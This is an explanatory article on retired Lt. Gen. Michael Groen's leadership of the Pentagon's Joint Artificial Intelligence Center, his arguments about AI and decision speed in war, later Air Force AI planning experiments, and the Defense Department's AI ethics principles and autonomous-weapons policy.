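# Michael Groen on artificial intelligence in warfare

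## Groen's appointment and his plan for the Pentagon's AI center, 2020–2021

Michael S. Groen is a retired US Marine Corps lieutenant general who led the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), the Pentagon office responsible for speeding up the US military's adoption of artificial intelligence. He took over on October 1, 2020, and was still director in May 2022, though some accounts end his term in 2021. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which absorbed the JAIC, reached full operating capability on June 1, 2022, according to its *News / Media*. During and after his time as director, Groen argued that AI would decide future wars and that much of the AI the military needed already existed. He thought the Department of Defense lacked "implementation", his word for putting existing AI into daily use.

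He came to the subject from military intelligence. His official biography, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center's *Lieutenant General Michael S. Groen*, lists an engineering degree from Calvin College in Michigan and master's degrees in systems management, electrical engineering and applied physics. He joined the 1st Marine Division as deputy intelligence officer in 2003, became its senior intelligence officer in 2004, and served with it in Iraq. He later directed intelligence for the whole Marine Corps and, in 2018 and 2019, for the Joint Staff, which supports the country's highest-ranking military officer. In his last post before the JAIC, he was the National Security Agency's deputy chief of computer network operations, which collects intelligence from others' networks.

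Groen's intelligence background shows in how he talked about AI. An intelligence officer's job is to find the fact a commander's decision depends on, and Groen gave the JAIC nearly the same job. Two weeks after taking over, he joined an online lecture at the Naval Postgraduate School, where a student had asked what serving troops could do for the center. *Leaders Discuss Artificial Intelligence for National Security in Naval Postgraduate School Guest* (Tonthat, 2020) reports his answer: "What we need are warfighters." He explained that a data scientist has to sit down with someone who knows how an artillery decision, for example, gets made and what information goes into it. Without that person, he said, AI applied to the decision is useless.

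### The center he inherited

The idea for a central AI office dates from October 2016, when the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, recommended one in its first set of proposals, according to GovAI's *JAIC*. The next year, the Pentagon demonstrated AI's practical use with Project Maven, which applied machine learning to sift drone video from Syria and Iraq. Until then, analysts had been watching screens for 12 hours a day. On June 27, 2018, Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan signed the memo that created the JAIC. He put it under the department's chief information officer and asked it for common standards, tools and shared data, according to Breaking Defense's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Created Under DoD CIO* (2018). Projects under $15 million stayed with the military service or agency that ran them.

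The first director was Jack Shanahan, an Air Force lieutenant general and no relation to the deputy secretary. Under him, the center built AI tools. In *A View from the CT Foxhole*, an interview published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, he listed projects on helicopter maintenance, wildfires and floods, network security, information operations and office automation, with "joint warfighting" to follow. The maintenance project tried to predict failures in H-60 helicopters, and the center sent its first model to an Army special operations aviation regiment in March 2019, Executive Gov (2019) reported. For wildfires, drones filmed the burning area and firefighters received maps of the outbreaks on hand-held devices. The National Guard later took over the wildfire tool.

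Shanahan left in June 2020, and Nand Mulchandani, the chief technology officer, ran the center until Groen arrived. By then the staff had grown from about 30 to more than 200. Groen also inherited a five-year order worth up to $800 million, which the JAIC had awarded in May to the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton to supply AI for the battlefield. It was the center's largest award to that point, according to Defense Daily.

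### JAIC 2.0

Groen presented his plan for changing this, which he called JAIC 2.0, on November 6, 2020, at CSIS's online event *Enabling the 21st Century Operator*. He thought the center's more than 30 projects were valuable but insufficient. In its early days, he said, the JAIC had built technologies "and then tried to find a market for them". Under the new "problem-pull" approach, staff would find out which problems mattered most and direct the technology toward those.

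Thirty good products could not change the department as a whole, partly because the JAIC was too small to write software for every unit that might use it, as Groen himself said. Roll Call's *Pentagon aims to spread artificial intelligence across military services* (2021) reported that the Pentagon had requested $841 million for AI in fiscal 2021, including $290.7 million for the JAIC. The department's organization was also an obstacle. A tool built for one office runs on that office's data and fits its procedures, so the next office has to start again. "We stovepipe by service," Groen said in National Defense Magazine's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Embarks on Next Chapter* (2020), and he went on to add function and region. In Pentagon usage, a stovepipe is a unit that passes information up and down its own chain and never sideways. Congress had asked the JAIC for an inventory of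 all the department's AI programs, and the center was still compiling it in January 2021, which lends his point some support.

So the JAIC would become an "enabling" center. It would still make some products, but it was supposed to have most of its effect by helping others make theirs. "AI is not IT," Groen told reporters on November 24, 2020, in a briefing recorded on video as *Top Defense Official for Artificial Intelligence Briefs Reporters* (Department of Defense, 2020). He meant that no contractor would deliver it in a box, and no technician would show an officer how to log in. The hard part was what he called decision engineering, which required leaders to ask how they make a decision, what data drives it, whether they have that data, and whether they can get at it. In *The Military's Biggest AI Challenge* (Cox, 2020), Groen describes a leader who thinks, "I could make a better decision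 if I knew 'X,'" and the JAIC's task was to help that leader find X.

The center would send out "fly-away teams" of staff who knew data to ask those questions in person. It also set up a missions directorate to work with the rest of the department, according to Doubleday's *JAIC director* (2020). A team would look at what data a unit held, say what the unit had to fix before any AI could run on it, and help find a solution. This enabling role was both a strategy for change and a way to stay within a budget. Groen said in Nextgov's *JAIC focuses on warfighting capabilities* (2020) that with unlimited money the JAIC might build the algorithm itself, but with limited money the best it could sometimes do was introduce the unit to a contractor who had done similar work.

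The JAIC's main offering for such a unit was the Joint Common Foundation, a shared cloud platform for developing AI. In August 2020 the Defense Information Systems Agency had awarded Deloitte a contract worth up to $106 million to design and build it. Users would be able to store data, write and train models, and test them before fielding. The software came with "soft services", such as ethics training and help with buying AI, according to FedScoop's *For the military, ‘AI is not IT’* (2020). Groen had in mind "disadvantaged users", units with no data scientists or algorithms of their own. He expected a first working version in early 2021. A separate $10 billion Pentagon cloud project was held up in court because Amazon had challenged its award to Microsoft. Groen said this was not slowing AI work, since the department already used commercial clouds and could move between them.

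Groen relied on committees to get the services to record their data in the same way, since a platform would not make them do so. In an early 2021 interview with Breaking Defense, he called this approach "enterprise governance". The JAIC ran an executive steering group, and Lieutenant General Dennis Crall, the Joint Staff's director for command, control and communications, played a key part in leading and coordinating the work. They wanted common technical standards so that an Army system could read what a Navy system produced. Crall was about to open a high-level conference to start what Breaking Defense described as a "do or die" drive for these standards. The arrangement depended on persuasion. Each service was building its own AI and its own command network, and Groen wanted to connect these systems without stopping the services from building them.

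Congress gave him two more tools in the defense policy act for fiscal 2021, which became law on January 1, 2021. The first was authority to sign contracts. Until then the JAIC had usually bought through the General Services Administration or the Defense Innovation Unit, another Pentagon office, and Jack Shanahan had complained in May 2020 that this slowed the JAIC down. In C4ISRNET's *Congress wants to boost the prominence of Pentagon's AI center* (2020), Lindsey Sheppard of CSIS said that an office could have a clear need and a good solution and still wait years for a contract it could use.

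The authority was narrower than the coverage suggested. Under section 808 of the act, which Wifcon's *Acquisition Authority of the Director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center* reproduces, the director could commit no more than $75 million a year to new contracts, about a quarter of the JAIC's budget request. Five years at that limit would total $375 million, less than half the potential value of the Booz Allen order alone. The center would get an acquisition executive and at least 10 staff, all from the department's existing personnel. It could not use the authority until 30 days after Congress received a plan, and it had to demonstrate a working result by March 15, 2022. The authority would expire on October 1, 2025. The limit still allowed many small purchases, which was what Groen wanted. He hoped to bring in "small innovative companies" that had never dealt with the Pentagon.

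Groen's plan relied on Tradewind, a marketplace for small AI projects. The JAIC advertised that a company that won a contract in January could have a prototype out in March and be in full production by June. The actual pace appears to have been slower. The center announced in February 2021 that it was laying Tradewind's foundation, and its news list includes project agreements for the Navy and the Space Force in March 2022.

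The second instrument was a new reporting line. According to Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2021* (2021), the director would now report to the deputy secretary of defense instead of the chief information officer, and a board of outside experts would advise the center. The old arrangement had been awkward for Groen, who often said that AI is not IT. The deputy secretary is the department's second-ranking official and has authority over the military services that the JAIC lacked. Sheppard thought the new position would also help keep AI a priority through the change of administration that winter.

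### One tool, from question to use

The JAIC project in the following example is hypothetical. Its elements come from the Breaking Defense interview, in which Groen imagined separate streams of data on targets, artillery, ammunition convoys and fuel depots.

Suppose an artillery commander wants to know which batteries will run out of shells before the next convoy reaches them. A battery that has 400 shells and fires 50 an hour will run out in eight hours, two hours before a convoy that is ten hours away arrives. But the rate of fire and the arrival time are both estimates, and the staff has to redo the calculation for every battery throughout the day. A model trained on past operations might produce better estimates.

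A fly-away team from the JAIC visits and asks where the unit keeps its data. It finds that the batteries report shells by radio but nobody records the reports, and that the convoys have trackers whose output the artillery's software cannot read. An AI has nothing to learn from yet, so the unit has to start saving its reports, and somebody has to convert the convoy data. Common standards from the steering group would have made the conversion unnecessary.

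During development, gunners and supply officers work with a data scientist to draw a flow chart of how they currently decide on resupply. An AI specialist builds a model only after the chart is finished. The unit has no programmers, so it either works on the Joint Common Foundation with the JAIC's help or hires a small company through a JAIC contract.

To test the tool, the team holds back records from several exercises and compares the model's forecasts with what happened. It counts missed shortages separately from false alarms because a missed shortage leaves guns unable to fire, while a false alarm wastes a truck journey. Groen said that the JAIC's help would routinely come with ethics and good testing practice. Here, that would include checking the tool against the ethical principles for AI that the department had adopted in February 2020.

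In use, the tool predicts that one battery will run short, and the commander decides whether to reroute a convoy. The staff records whether the prediction was right and retrains the model when the pattern of fighting changes.

The JAIC can help produce the answer, but it cannot supply the question or get people into the habit of acting on the answer. Groen said that "How do we want to fight?" was a question for warfighters, not IT people. The tool could also easily work well for one brigade and never reach another.

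### What stood in the way

The first obstacle Groen named in early 2021 was data. If you don't have a handle on your data, he said, "then you can't do AI". The department was overwhelmed with data, but it was in so many formats that users could not share it. He contrasted this with a phone, which can find a restaurant, show its reviews and give directions because many businesses publish data that any app can read.

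Groen saw culture and process as the biggest barriers to adopting AI, according to Waterman (2021) in *JAIC Chief*. That month the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had chartered, had called for the country to be "AI ready" by 2025. At an event with Katharina McFarland, one of the commission's members, Groen said that the most significant challenge was the belief that AI is "some future thing", according to Breaking Defense's *Get US ‘AI Ready’ By 2025* (2021). He also spoke of a "culture of individual service development", though he thought it was shifting. He said that how to secure the systems and their data kept him up at night.

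Another problem was scale. *If DoD Wants AI In Its Future, It Must Start Now* (Lopez, 2021) reports Groen's remark to an industry audience in March that "1,000 flowers" were blooming across the department. He welcomed these projects, but AI was still not in use at scale. For Groen, scale began when one data-driven process could drive another, not just when the department had more tools. For example, the ammunition forecast above might be used to schedule convoys, and the convoy schedule to order fuel. Small projects developed separately do not connect like that by themselves, and the founding memo had left the smallest ones outside the JAIC's control.

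Culture may deserve a little less of the blame. A few months earlier, Groen himself had called cost "certainly a limiting factor for the JAIC," as reported in Edwards (2020), *JAIC’s Lt. Gen. Michael Groen*. Government Executive's *This is How ‘Cultural Artifacts’ Impede the Defense Department's Ability to Go* (2022) later ranked the budget process beside culture as the largest obstacles to widespread use. Even an officer persuaded by the case for decision engineering needs money in that year's budget to act on it.

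On April 9, 2021, six months into the new approach, Groen said it had brought more unity of effort but he did not think it was moving fast enough, FedScoop's *Six months into JAIC 2.0, DOD still needs to move faster on* reported. He listed questions about the speed of breaking up stovepipes, sharing data and bringing in new technology. "I lay awake at night and say the answer is 'no,'" he said, according to MeriTalk's *JAIC 2.0 Needs to Move Faster on AI, Director Says*.

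## The argument that AI would decide the speed of war, 2020–2021

Groen's impatience came from a comparison with the First World War, which he made on November 6, 2020, in the talk at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) where he also presented JAIC 2.0. "Let me start in 1914," he told the moderator, as Breaking Defense reported. Officers that year had probably ridden in a train and talked on the telephone, and they had heard of airplanes, but they still sent cavalry with lances against machine guns. Groen feared that American commanders would make a similar mistake by running their headquarters by hand against an enemy that used AI.

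He expanded the argument in a January 2021 op-ed, *Uncle Sam Needs AI, ASAP*. Engines, railroads, telephones, radio, machine guns and aircraft all appeared gradually and well before 1914, but even armies that had adopted them failed to imagine their combined effect, which Groen called foreseeable but not foreseen. He wrote that information technology was now just as familiar. Everyone in the military used search engines and cloud computing in private life, but the military used much less of this technology to fight. He argued that a force that kept coordinating by hand would therefore lose to one that had integrated its data. Since the technology already existed, he thought the military needed to implement it.

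In 1914 both sides had machine guns and misjudged them, and the result on the Western Front was years of deadlock. That is a good warning about failing to think a technology through, but it doesn't show that the side that adapts first will win. The fall of France in 1940, an example that came from the Breaking Defense reporter, supports that claim better. The French had more tanks than the Germans, but German commanders made decisions faster, partly because they put radios in every vehicle they could, while most French tank commanders used signal flags.

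The reporter also supplied the theory, which came from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel. Boyd described combat as a loop in which each side observes the situation, orients itself, decides and acts. The side that completes the loop faster changes the situation before the other side has acted, so the slower side's orders are out of date. Groen does not mention Boyd in the op-ed; his own terms were "tempo" and "decision cycles".

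### What Groen saw, and what he imagined

Groen drew his evidence that American staffs were slow from his career as an intelligence officer, which included service in Iraq. Intelligence, artillery and air support, troop movements and supplies each had a separate manual process. Officers briefed the commander from a PowerPoint chart they had made the day before, so it didn't show what the enemy was doing by the time of the briefing. "We sent small units into very dangerous places, without access to current intel," he said. A unit under fire often had to radio for help and wait while some level of command worked out how to support it.

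This first-hand testimony is persuasive about the delays but less so about the need for AI. A patrol that lacks the latest report has partly a communications problem, and better radios and a shared database would have solved some of it. Groen also thought that forces could usually survive such delays against the Iraqi army or the Taliban, but not against a modern, well-armed enemy.

Groen had no example of a war against that kind of enemy, so he opened the op-ed with a fictional after-action report, the account a unit writes after a fight. The defeated force had tried to run its campaign through chat rooms and email. By the time its staff understood what was happening, the fight had moved to another region or domain. "Why were we so slow?" the fictional officer asks. Groen added that America's "threats" had already seized the chance to use military AI at scale, but the op-ed gives no example.

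The officer also asks how the enemy knew where they were, a question Groen took up in an interview with Breaking Defense (2021). A manual headquarters needs tents full of people, along with generators and antennas, and an enemy can detect all of this. Groen called such a headquarters a "rocket magnet". If AI took over watching drone video and tracking supplies, the headquarters could shrink, which would be useful even if the AI saved no time.

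### A six-hour decision cycle

An invented example shows how much time AI might save. A headquarters needs six hours to turn events into orders: two to collect reports, three to analyze them and one to issue the orders. Its enemy does the same in two hours. When the headquarters issues an order, the newest report behind it is four hours old, and the enemy has made two decisions since then. In a day, the enemy makes 12 decisions to the headquarters' four.

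Now AI cuts the analysis from three hours to ten minutes. That stage is 18 times as fast, but the whole cycle still takes three hours and ten minutes, so the headquarters is not quite twice as fast. It completes seven full cycles a day, while the enemy completes 12. The bigger gain is more recent information. The newest report is now 70 minutes old when the order goes out, and the enemy has made at most one new decision since that report.

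An even faster AI would hardly help, because even if the analysis were instant, people would still take three hours to collect reports and issue orders. To match the enemy, the headquarters has to cut that time to an hour and fifty minutes.

To solve this problem, Groen proposed in the op-ed that decision engineering replace manual staff work. In the example, a commander who has already worked out what data each decision needs knows which few facts the next order depends on, so the staff can have those facts arrive continuously instead of spending two hours gathering everything. Groen also saw limits to speeding up a single stage. He told the CSIS audience that organizations usually begin by adding AI to their existing workflows, to avoid "spooking the herd", but that this "will only get you so far".

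The quick analysis may also be wrong. Suppose the AI mistakes a decoy for the main attack, and the staff notices only when the next cycle's reports come in. The wrong order goes out after three hours and ten minutes and the corrected one after six hours and twenty minutes. A slow staff that got the answer right the first time would have sent the correct order 20 minutes sooner, and no unit would have spent three hours going to the wrong place.

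If such mistakes only caused delay, the fast headquarters could make many of them and still be quicker on average. With a probability *p* of being right in each cycle, it needs an average of 1/*p* cycles, or 190/*p* minutes, to reach a correct order. That equals the slow staff's 360 minutes when *p* is about 0.53, so a fast headquarters that is right 60 percent of the time would, on average, beat a slow one that is never wrong. But a wrong order can also send a battalion into an ambush, and the next cycle can't undo that loss. The AI has to be much more reliable than 53 percent for any order that carries this risk.

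### An old promise

The Diplomat (2020) responded to Groen's talk that same month with an article titled *Military AI: In Deep Learning We Trust?* It accepted his basic argument but noted that the US military had tried to take advantage of the information revolution before. In the years around the 1991 Gulf War, enthusiasts for a "Revolution in Military Affairs" wanted to link sensors and weapons through fast networks, for much the same reason. In Iraq and Afghanistan, American forces kept very detailed records of attacks, and the Pentagon's research agency funded a project that combined many kinds of data to support decisions in Afghanistan.

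The Diplomat also doubted that the technology was ready. It argued that software for recognizing targets in radar images was still in development, and that machine translation that accurately preserved meaning was only a proof of concept. It added that the services had to standardize their data before AI could help run a joint headquarters.

Groen agreed about the data, and he was trying to get the services to accept common standards. The main dispute was over readiness, since he had written that a lack of technology was clearly not the problem. The Diplomat's remark about translation now looks mistaken, but its comparison with the 1990s is more convincing, because fast networks deliver more reports to a staff that still has to read them. In the six-hour example, a better network speeds up the collection and the orders but not the three hours of analysis. AI is a new kind of help only if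 it can do that analysis well.

Groen was more cautious than the image of lancers suggests. AI is "not a panacea", he said at CSIS, and "friction will always be with us". Friction is the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz's word for the mishaps and confusion that make simple things hard in war. Groen wanted to reduce it enough for American forces to act faster than their enemy. He told Breaking Defense that AI could help a commander simulate the results of moving left or right, but would not "turn everybody into a Napoleon".

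### The Air Force's DASH experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force began to test part of this idea in a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each two-week event, software teams built tools for one kind of decision. Air battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight, then tried the tools in a simulated battle.

The first DASH, in April 2025, was about working out which actions are possible and permissible against something on the battlefield. In the official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), battle managers went through one scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with the new software. With the software, their average decision time fell to a seventh. The software also produced three times as many valid solutions as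 people did alone, with about the same error rate. Since the assisted run came second, practice may explain some of the improvement.

In July, the task was to choose the best weapon for a target. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reported that the software responded in under ten seconds and was about as accurate as people. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour.

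The size of the speed-up depends on what is counted. Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the Air Force's battle-management program, said that people had made three plans in about 16 minutes and AI had made ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense calculated in *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that AI had made 400 times as many plans per second. Colonel John Ohlund, who ran the experiments, said in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) that the machines had made recommendations 16 times faster.

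Claude also said that some of the AI's plans would not have worked because of subtle mistakes, such as not allowing for the right sensor in certain weather. He expected that a person would have to check the plans and make the decision for the foreseeable future. Checking could take a lot of work, since 6,000 solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem. Only about 70 percent of one company's recommendations were valid, although a single fix would have raised this above 90 percent. At 70 percent, 90 of every 300 solutions are invalid. The software ranked its suggestions, which helps if it ranks the invalid ones last.

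The best support for Groen's argument comes from the third DASH, in September 2025, where people and AI tools planned whole courses of action, such as a bomber raid with refueling and jamming. According to Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the tools needed less than a minute and people needed about 19. Ninety-seven percent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent of the human plans.

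Ohlund explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) that the comparison was not quite fair. The organizers had deliberately put the people under stress and given them problems outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company with the best tool had cleaned up all the data beforehand. Weather, the subject of Claude's example, was a factor only when the organizers announced an event such as an airfield closure. The comparison also sets the best tool's score of 97 percent against a score of 48 percent for people in general. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps toward a plan that a force can execute.

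In May 2026, the Air Force joined the tasks from all three experiments into one workflow, which comes closer to speeding up a whole cycle. Henley (2026), *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, reports Captain Adam Sochia's personal estimate that his team could now finish five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one task had taken a week earlier. Ohlund told DefenseScoop, in *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), that the analysis was still under way but that early trends showed much faster decisions.

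The experiments are good evidence that AI can shorten the analysis stage, and some evidence that it can improve the plans. They are weaker evidence for Groen's 2021 claim that the technology was already available, because the teams used 2025 tools. The published figures cover the speed, number and quality of plans, but don't show whether the faster side would have won.

### When the staff trusts the machine

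First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in the third DASH, called some of the AI's plans "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. But *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a wargame at the US Army War College on July 18, 2025, in which an AI's plan misled one team. The team could use Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o model, and asked it for a plan as soon as the rules allowed. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources, and the players took 30 minutes to notice. Even then, one of them said, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

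Their other example is from an exercise on July 1, in which student Army strategists had to recommend a US response to a Chinese cyberattack. The students never considered Taiwan, and Donovan's output did not mention it. Wilcox and Metcalf argue that generative AI, by design, cannot reason to something without precedent in its data. One exercise is too little evidence for that conclusion, and Wilcox and Metcalf themselves call their evidence anecdotal. The scenario did not mention Taiwan, the students missed it too, and models much stronger than GPT-4o now exist.

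The July 18 game is the more worrying of the two for Groen's argument, because the failure was partly human. A better model will make fewer bad plans, but a staff that has seen it succeed many times may check its work less. Wilcox and Metcalf want planners to think a problem through themselves before they consult the AI. In the six-hour example, half an hour of this would lengthen the AI-assisted cycle to three hours and forty minutes, still two hours and twenty minutes shorter than the manual one.

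## Ethics, autonomous weapons and China in his 2021 statements

In 2021 Groen worried more that commanders would trust AI too little than that they would trust it too much. That March he told a defense industry audience that commanders won't use a system they don't trust, according to Defense One's *China Is ‘Danger Close’ to US in AI Race* (2021). He rejected the suggestion that the Pentagon's ethical rules were slowing its AI. "From an ethical baseline comes trust in AI systems," he said. By this he largely meant testing, which would show that a system works, works where troops will use it, and works alongside other systems. In June, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks likewise called responsible AI the foundation of trust, according to the Department of Defense's *Deputy Defense Secretary Announces New Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2021).

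This argument gives an impatient general a practical reason to support ethics work. It is a weaker reply to the complaint about speed, because careful testing takes time. Testing causes no delay only if commanders would have refused to use the untested tool, and they might have used it. The War College players who accepted a plan because "the machine said it was okay" trusted a tool that had not been shown to be reliable. A commander can also use a reliable, trusted weapon unlawfully.

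Groen also described ethics as an American strength in the competition with China at a press briefing on April 9, 2021, with Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary and the vice chair of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). He listed "a rock solid ethical baseline" along with universities and small companies (Rev, *Pentagon Briefing Transcript on Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). He again explained this strength in terms of testing and trust in America's own systems. He did not name any system that the rules had stopped or should stop.

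### The five principles applied to one tool

The baseline was five ethical principles that the department had adopted on February 21, 2020. Hicks reaffirmed them in a memo of May 26, 2021 (reproduced in Department of Defense, 2021). They apply to all of the department's AI, from business software to autonomous combat systems, so they would cover a tool that scans drone footage and flags vehicles for an analyst.

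The first principle, that AI should be *responsible*, requires people to use "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for the AI they develop and deploy. If an AI flag leads to a strike on the wrong truck, an officer has to answer for it and can't blame the software.

*Equitable* means the department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias. A tool trained mostly on desert footage might mistake farm trucks for military ones more often in a green valley, which puts farmers there at greater risk. Bias can also make the tool useless. Mikel Rodriguez of MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government, told Defense One that companies' algorithms tend to suit balanced sets of examples, such as cats and dogs. But an enemy may have only one or two of the missile launchers the military is looking for.

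To be *traceable*, a system needs data sources, methods and documentation that people can audit, and its users need an appropriate understanding of how it works. Alka Patel, the JAIC's chief of responsible AI, said her office was documenting how data had been collected, where it came from and what it was for. An investigator could use such records to find out whether the vehicle tool's training data included any farm trucks.

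A *reliable* tool has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life. If the developers tested it only on daytime footage, nobody should rely on it at night. A *governable* tool can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people can switch it off. If it starts flagging school buses, the unit has to be able to notice, disengage it and go back to reviewing the footage themselves.

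None of the five says how many mistakes are too many. Words like "appropriate" and "deliberate" leave that to whoever writes the test.

### Tests and buying rules

Jane Pinelis, the JAIC's chief of testing, had that job. In August 2020 she said ethical requirements "are very qualitative" and that her staff had to turn them into something "very quantifiable", according to ExecutiveGov. JAIC (2020) described her team's purpose as assessing systems under operational conditions and against realistic threats, and telling decision-makers about the risks.

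Some of this translation is straightforward. Suppose the drone sees 2,000 vehicles, two of which are missile launchers. The tool flags both launchers and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other vehicles, or about 20. It classifies 99 percent of the vehicles correctly, but only two of its 22 flags are right. A tester could turn "responsible" into a rule that the analyst must have time to check all 22, and "equitable" into a limit on how much the rate of wrong flags may vary between regions.

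Missed launchers are harder to measure because there are so few to test on. Even a tool that finds only 74 percent of launchers would find all ten in a trial about one time in 20 (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). The trial also covers only launchers like those ten, whereas in a war the enemy will hide launchers under nets and in barns, and build decoys.

The strongest objection to Groen's case for trust rests on a 2025 finding by Carol Kuntz, a defense policy analyst, that the department lacks tools to predict how accurate and robust its algorithms will be in war. Even if the JAIC had completely solved the problem Pinelis described, of turning an ethical requirement into a number, it would still have faced the question of whether a number obtained in peacetime would hold in combat. If the department can't predict performance in war, a good test result justifies less trust than Groen claimed. Testing is still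 worth doing, since a tool that fails on a training range is unlikely to do better in combat.

As a partial answer, the May memo called for real-time monitoring, measures of an algorithm's confidence and feedback from users, all of which can reveal a failure after deployment. These are decent safeguards when an analyst checks every flag, but much weaker for a weapon that fires within seconds, because the feedback comes after the strike.

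The memo set up a working council of colonels and civilians of similar rank from across the department, coordinated by the JAIC's director. The council had 120 days, until September 23, to recommend how to write responsible AI into the requirements for purchases. A draft of the overall plan was due on August 24 and the final version on October 23. The principles were also supposed to be included in the requirements that the Joint Requirements Oversight Council approves for new military systems. At the April briefing, Work had said that the oversight council wasn't doing well enough at making programs ready for AI.

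Officials had promised guidance on applying the principles by February 2021, but the department missed that date, according to FedScoop's *Department of Defense AI ethics principles still lack implementation guidance* (2021). "We are making progress," Patel said on June 24, when she, Pinelis and Groen briefed reporters. The department had made some progress. The principles had appeared in contracts, and it was asking companies how they would apply them. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, told FedScoop that the world's best AI researchers had the same problem. He expected the solution to be a diffuse set of policies, procedures and offices more than any single document.

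FedScoop's *JAIC completes draft of AI ethics implementation guidance* reported that the JAIC later briefed Hicks on its draft but gave the public no details. Patel, who had concentrated on that draft, left after 20 months in the job, according to FedScoop (2021). An earlier commentary from RSIS (2020), a Singapore school of international studies, had identified a more basic weakness in the JAIC, whose mandate on ethics exceeded its authority and resources. The May memo helped a little by making the JAIC the department's coordinator for responsible AI and telling its director to assess and report on progress, but it gave him no power to stop another office's program.

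### What he said about autonomous weapons

The limits of the JAIC's authority mattered most for weapons, because it didn't build most of them. Groen said at the June briefing that "most AIs that run specific systems" came from the military services or were led by them, according to Defense Daily. The JAIC was concentrating on helping commanders decide, which he thought "matches the maturity of AI technology today", and would "go from there into other functions". Its ethical work extended beyond its own products. FedScoop had reported in 2020 that the planned guidance would cover everything from back-office software to lethal weapons.

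In April, an ABC News reporter asked Work about the weaponization of AI and the human element in AI, and asked Groen whether AI would turn China from a regional power into a global one. Groen brought up autonomous systems himself, saying China was exporting them to countries with ugly conflicts, "with no ethical baseline, no sets of controls, no transparency". He did not name the countries or the weapons. Work then discussed who was ahead in AI, and no one directly answered the question about weaponization.

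Later in the briefing, Work praised "human/machine collaboration", in which the machine does the calculations and the commander supplies the creativity and initiative. This describes planning and leaves open whether a person must approve each attack. Groen did not say in April that a person must. He objected to China's exporting autonomous systems without controls, which is narrower than objecting to autonomy itself.

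His position was compatible with American policy. A 2012 directive required that autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This wording is looser than the summary in PBS's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war*, which said the directive required humans to be in control of automated weapons. The directive didn't prohibit an officer from using judgment to choose an area, a time and a type of target, then launching a weapon that picks the individual targets itself. It also didn't require that the technology be transparent to the relevant personnel and that they be able to audit and explain it. A 2023 revision, which Scharre (2023) linked to the ethical principles, added this requirement, but in 2021 the principles had to cover it instead.

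The NSCAI went further than Groen did in public, opposing a global ban on autonomous weapons in its final report. Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021) presented the report to Congress on March 12 in *Joint Written Testimony*. The commission doubted that Russia and China would honor a ban. It also argued that properly designed and tested weapons could comply with the laws of war if a human commander or operator authorized their use. The second argument depends on the quality of the testing, so Kuntz's finding counts against it too.

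In April, Groen endorsed the commission's recommendations in general terms. This is thin evidence that he shared its view of a ban, which is one question in a report of more than 760 pages. When a reporter asked which recommendations the Pentagon rejected, he couldn't think of any "that we don't agree with". He said that close to a hundred were for the department to lead on and that about half of these, perhaps a little more, were already under way. He mentioned ethics, training and organization but not a ban.

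Outside the Pentagon, governments had been discussing autonomous weapons since 2014 under a United Nations convention on conventional weapons. They had not agreed on a definition, but in 2019 they agreed that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use force, according to CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). Five days after Groen's June briefing, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Statement to the informal discussions on autonomous weapon systems* (2021) warned that such weapons could erode human dignity and weaken accountability for harm. Better tests might help with accountability if they showed who had approved what, but they can't address the concern about dignity, which would apply even to a weapon that never hit the wrong target.

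Human Rights Watch (2021) reported that by that autumn most of the convention's member states wanted a new binding treaty, while a minority thought existing law was enough. The Pentagon's principles were closer to the minority's approach, because they regulate how the department develops and uses AI but do not ban any class of weapon.

The JAIC's own diplomacy had the more modest aim of helping friendly militaries compare their policies and problems in adopting AI, through a forum called the AI Partnership for Defense. Sixteen allied and partner nations attended its third meeting on May 26 and 27, 2021, according to JAIC's *DoD Joint AI Center Facilitates Third International AI Dialogue for Defense* (2021). Earlier meetings had dealt with ethical principles and with preparing data. The forum could spread good testing practice among allies, but it had no control over the Chinese exports that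 Groen complained about.

### Work's warning about China and Groen's additions

Work made the starkest statement about China at the April briefing. He said American technical predominance was "under severe threat" from China for the first time since the Second World War. He also called the rivalry a competition of values, in which authoritarian governments would use AI for surveillance and repression. Groen praised the commission's analysis and also criticized the surveillance, but he did not repeat the claim about predominance.

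Groen instead made an economic argument, citing forecasts of a $16 trillion AI economy within ten years, with gains in national output of up to 26 percent for China and 15 percent for the United States. That period roughly matched China's plan to dominate AI by 2030. He added that China moved technology from its companies straight into its armed forces without accountability or transparency. In March he had pointed out that the Pentagon was already writing budgets through 2027. "You know, to a Marine, that's danger close," he said, using the military term for fire that lands near one's own troops.

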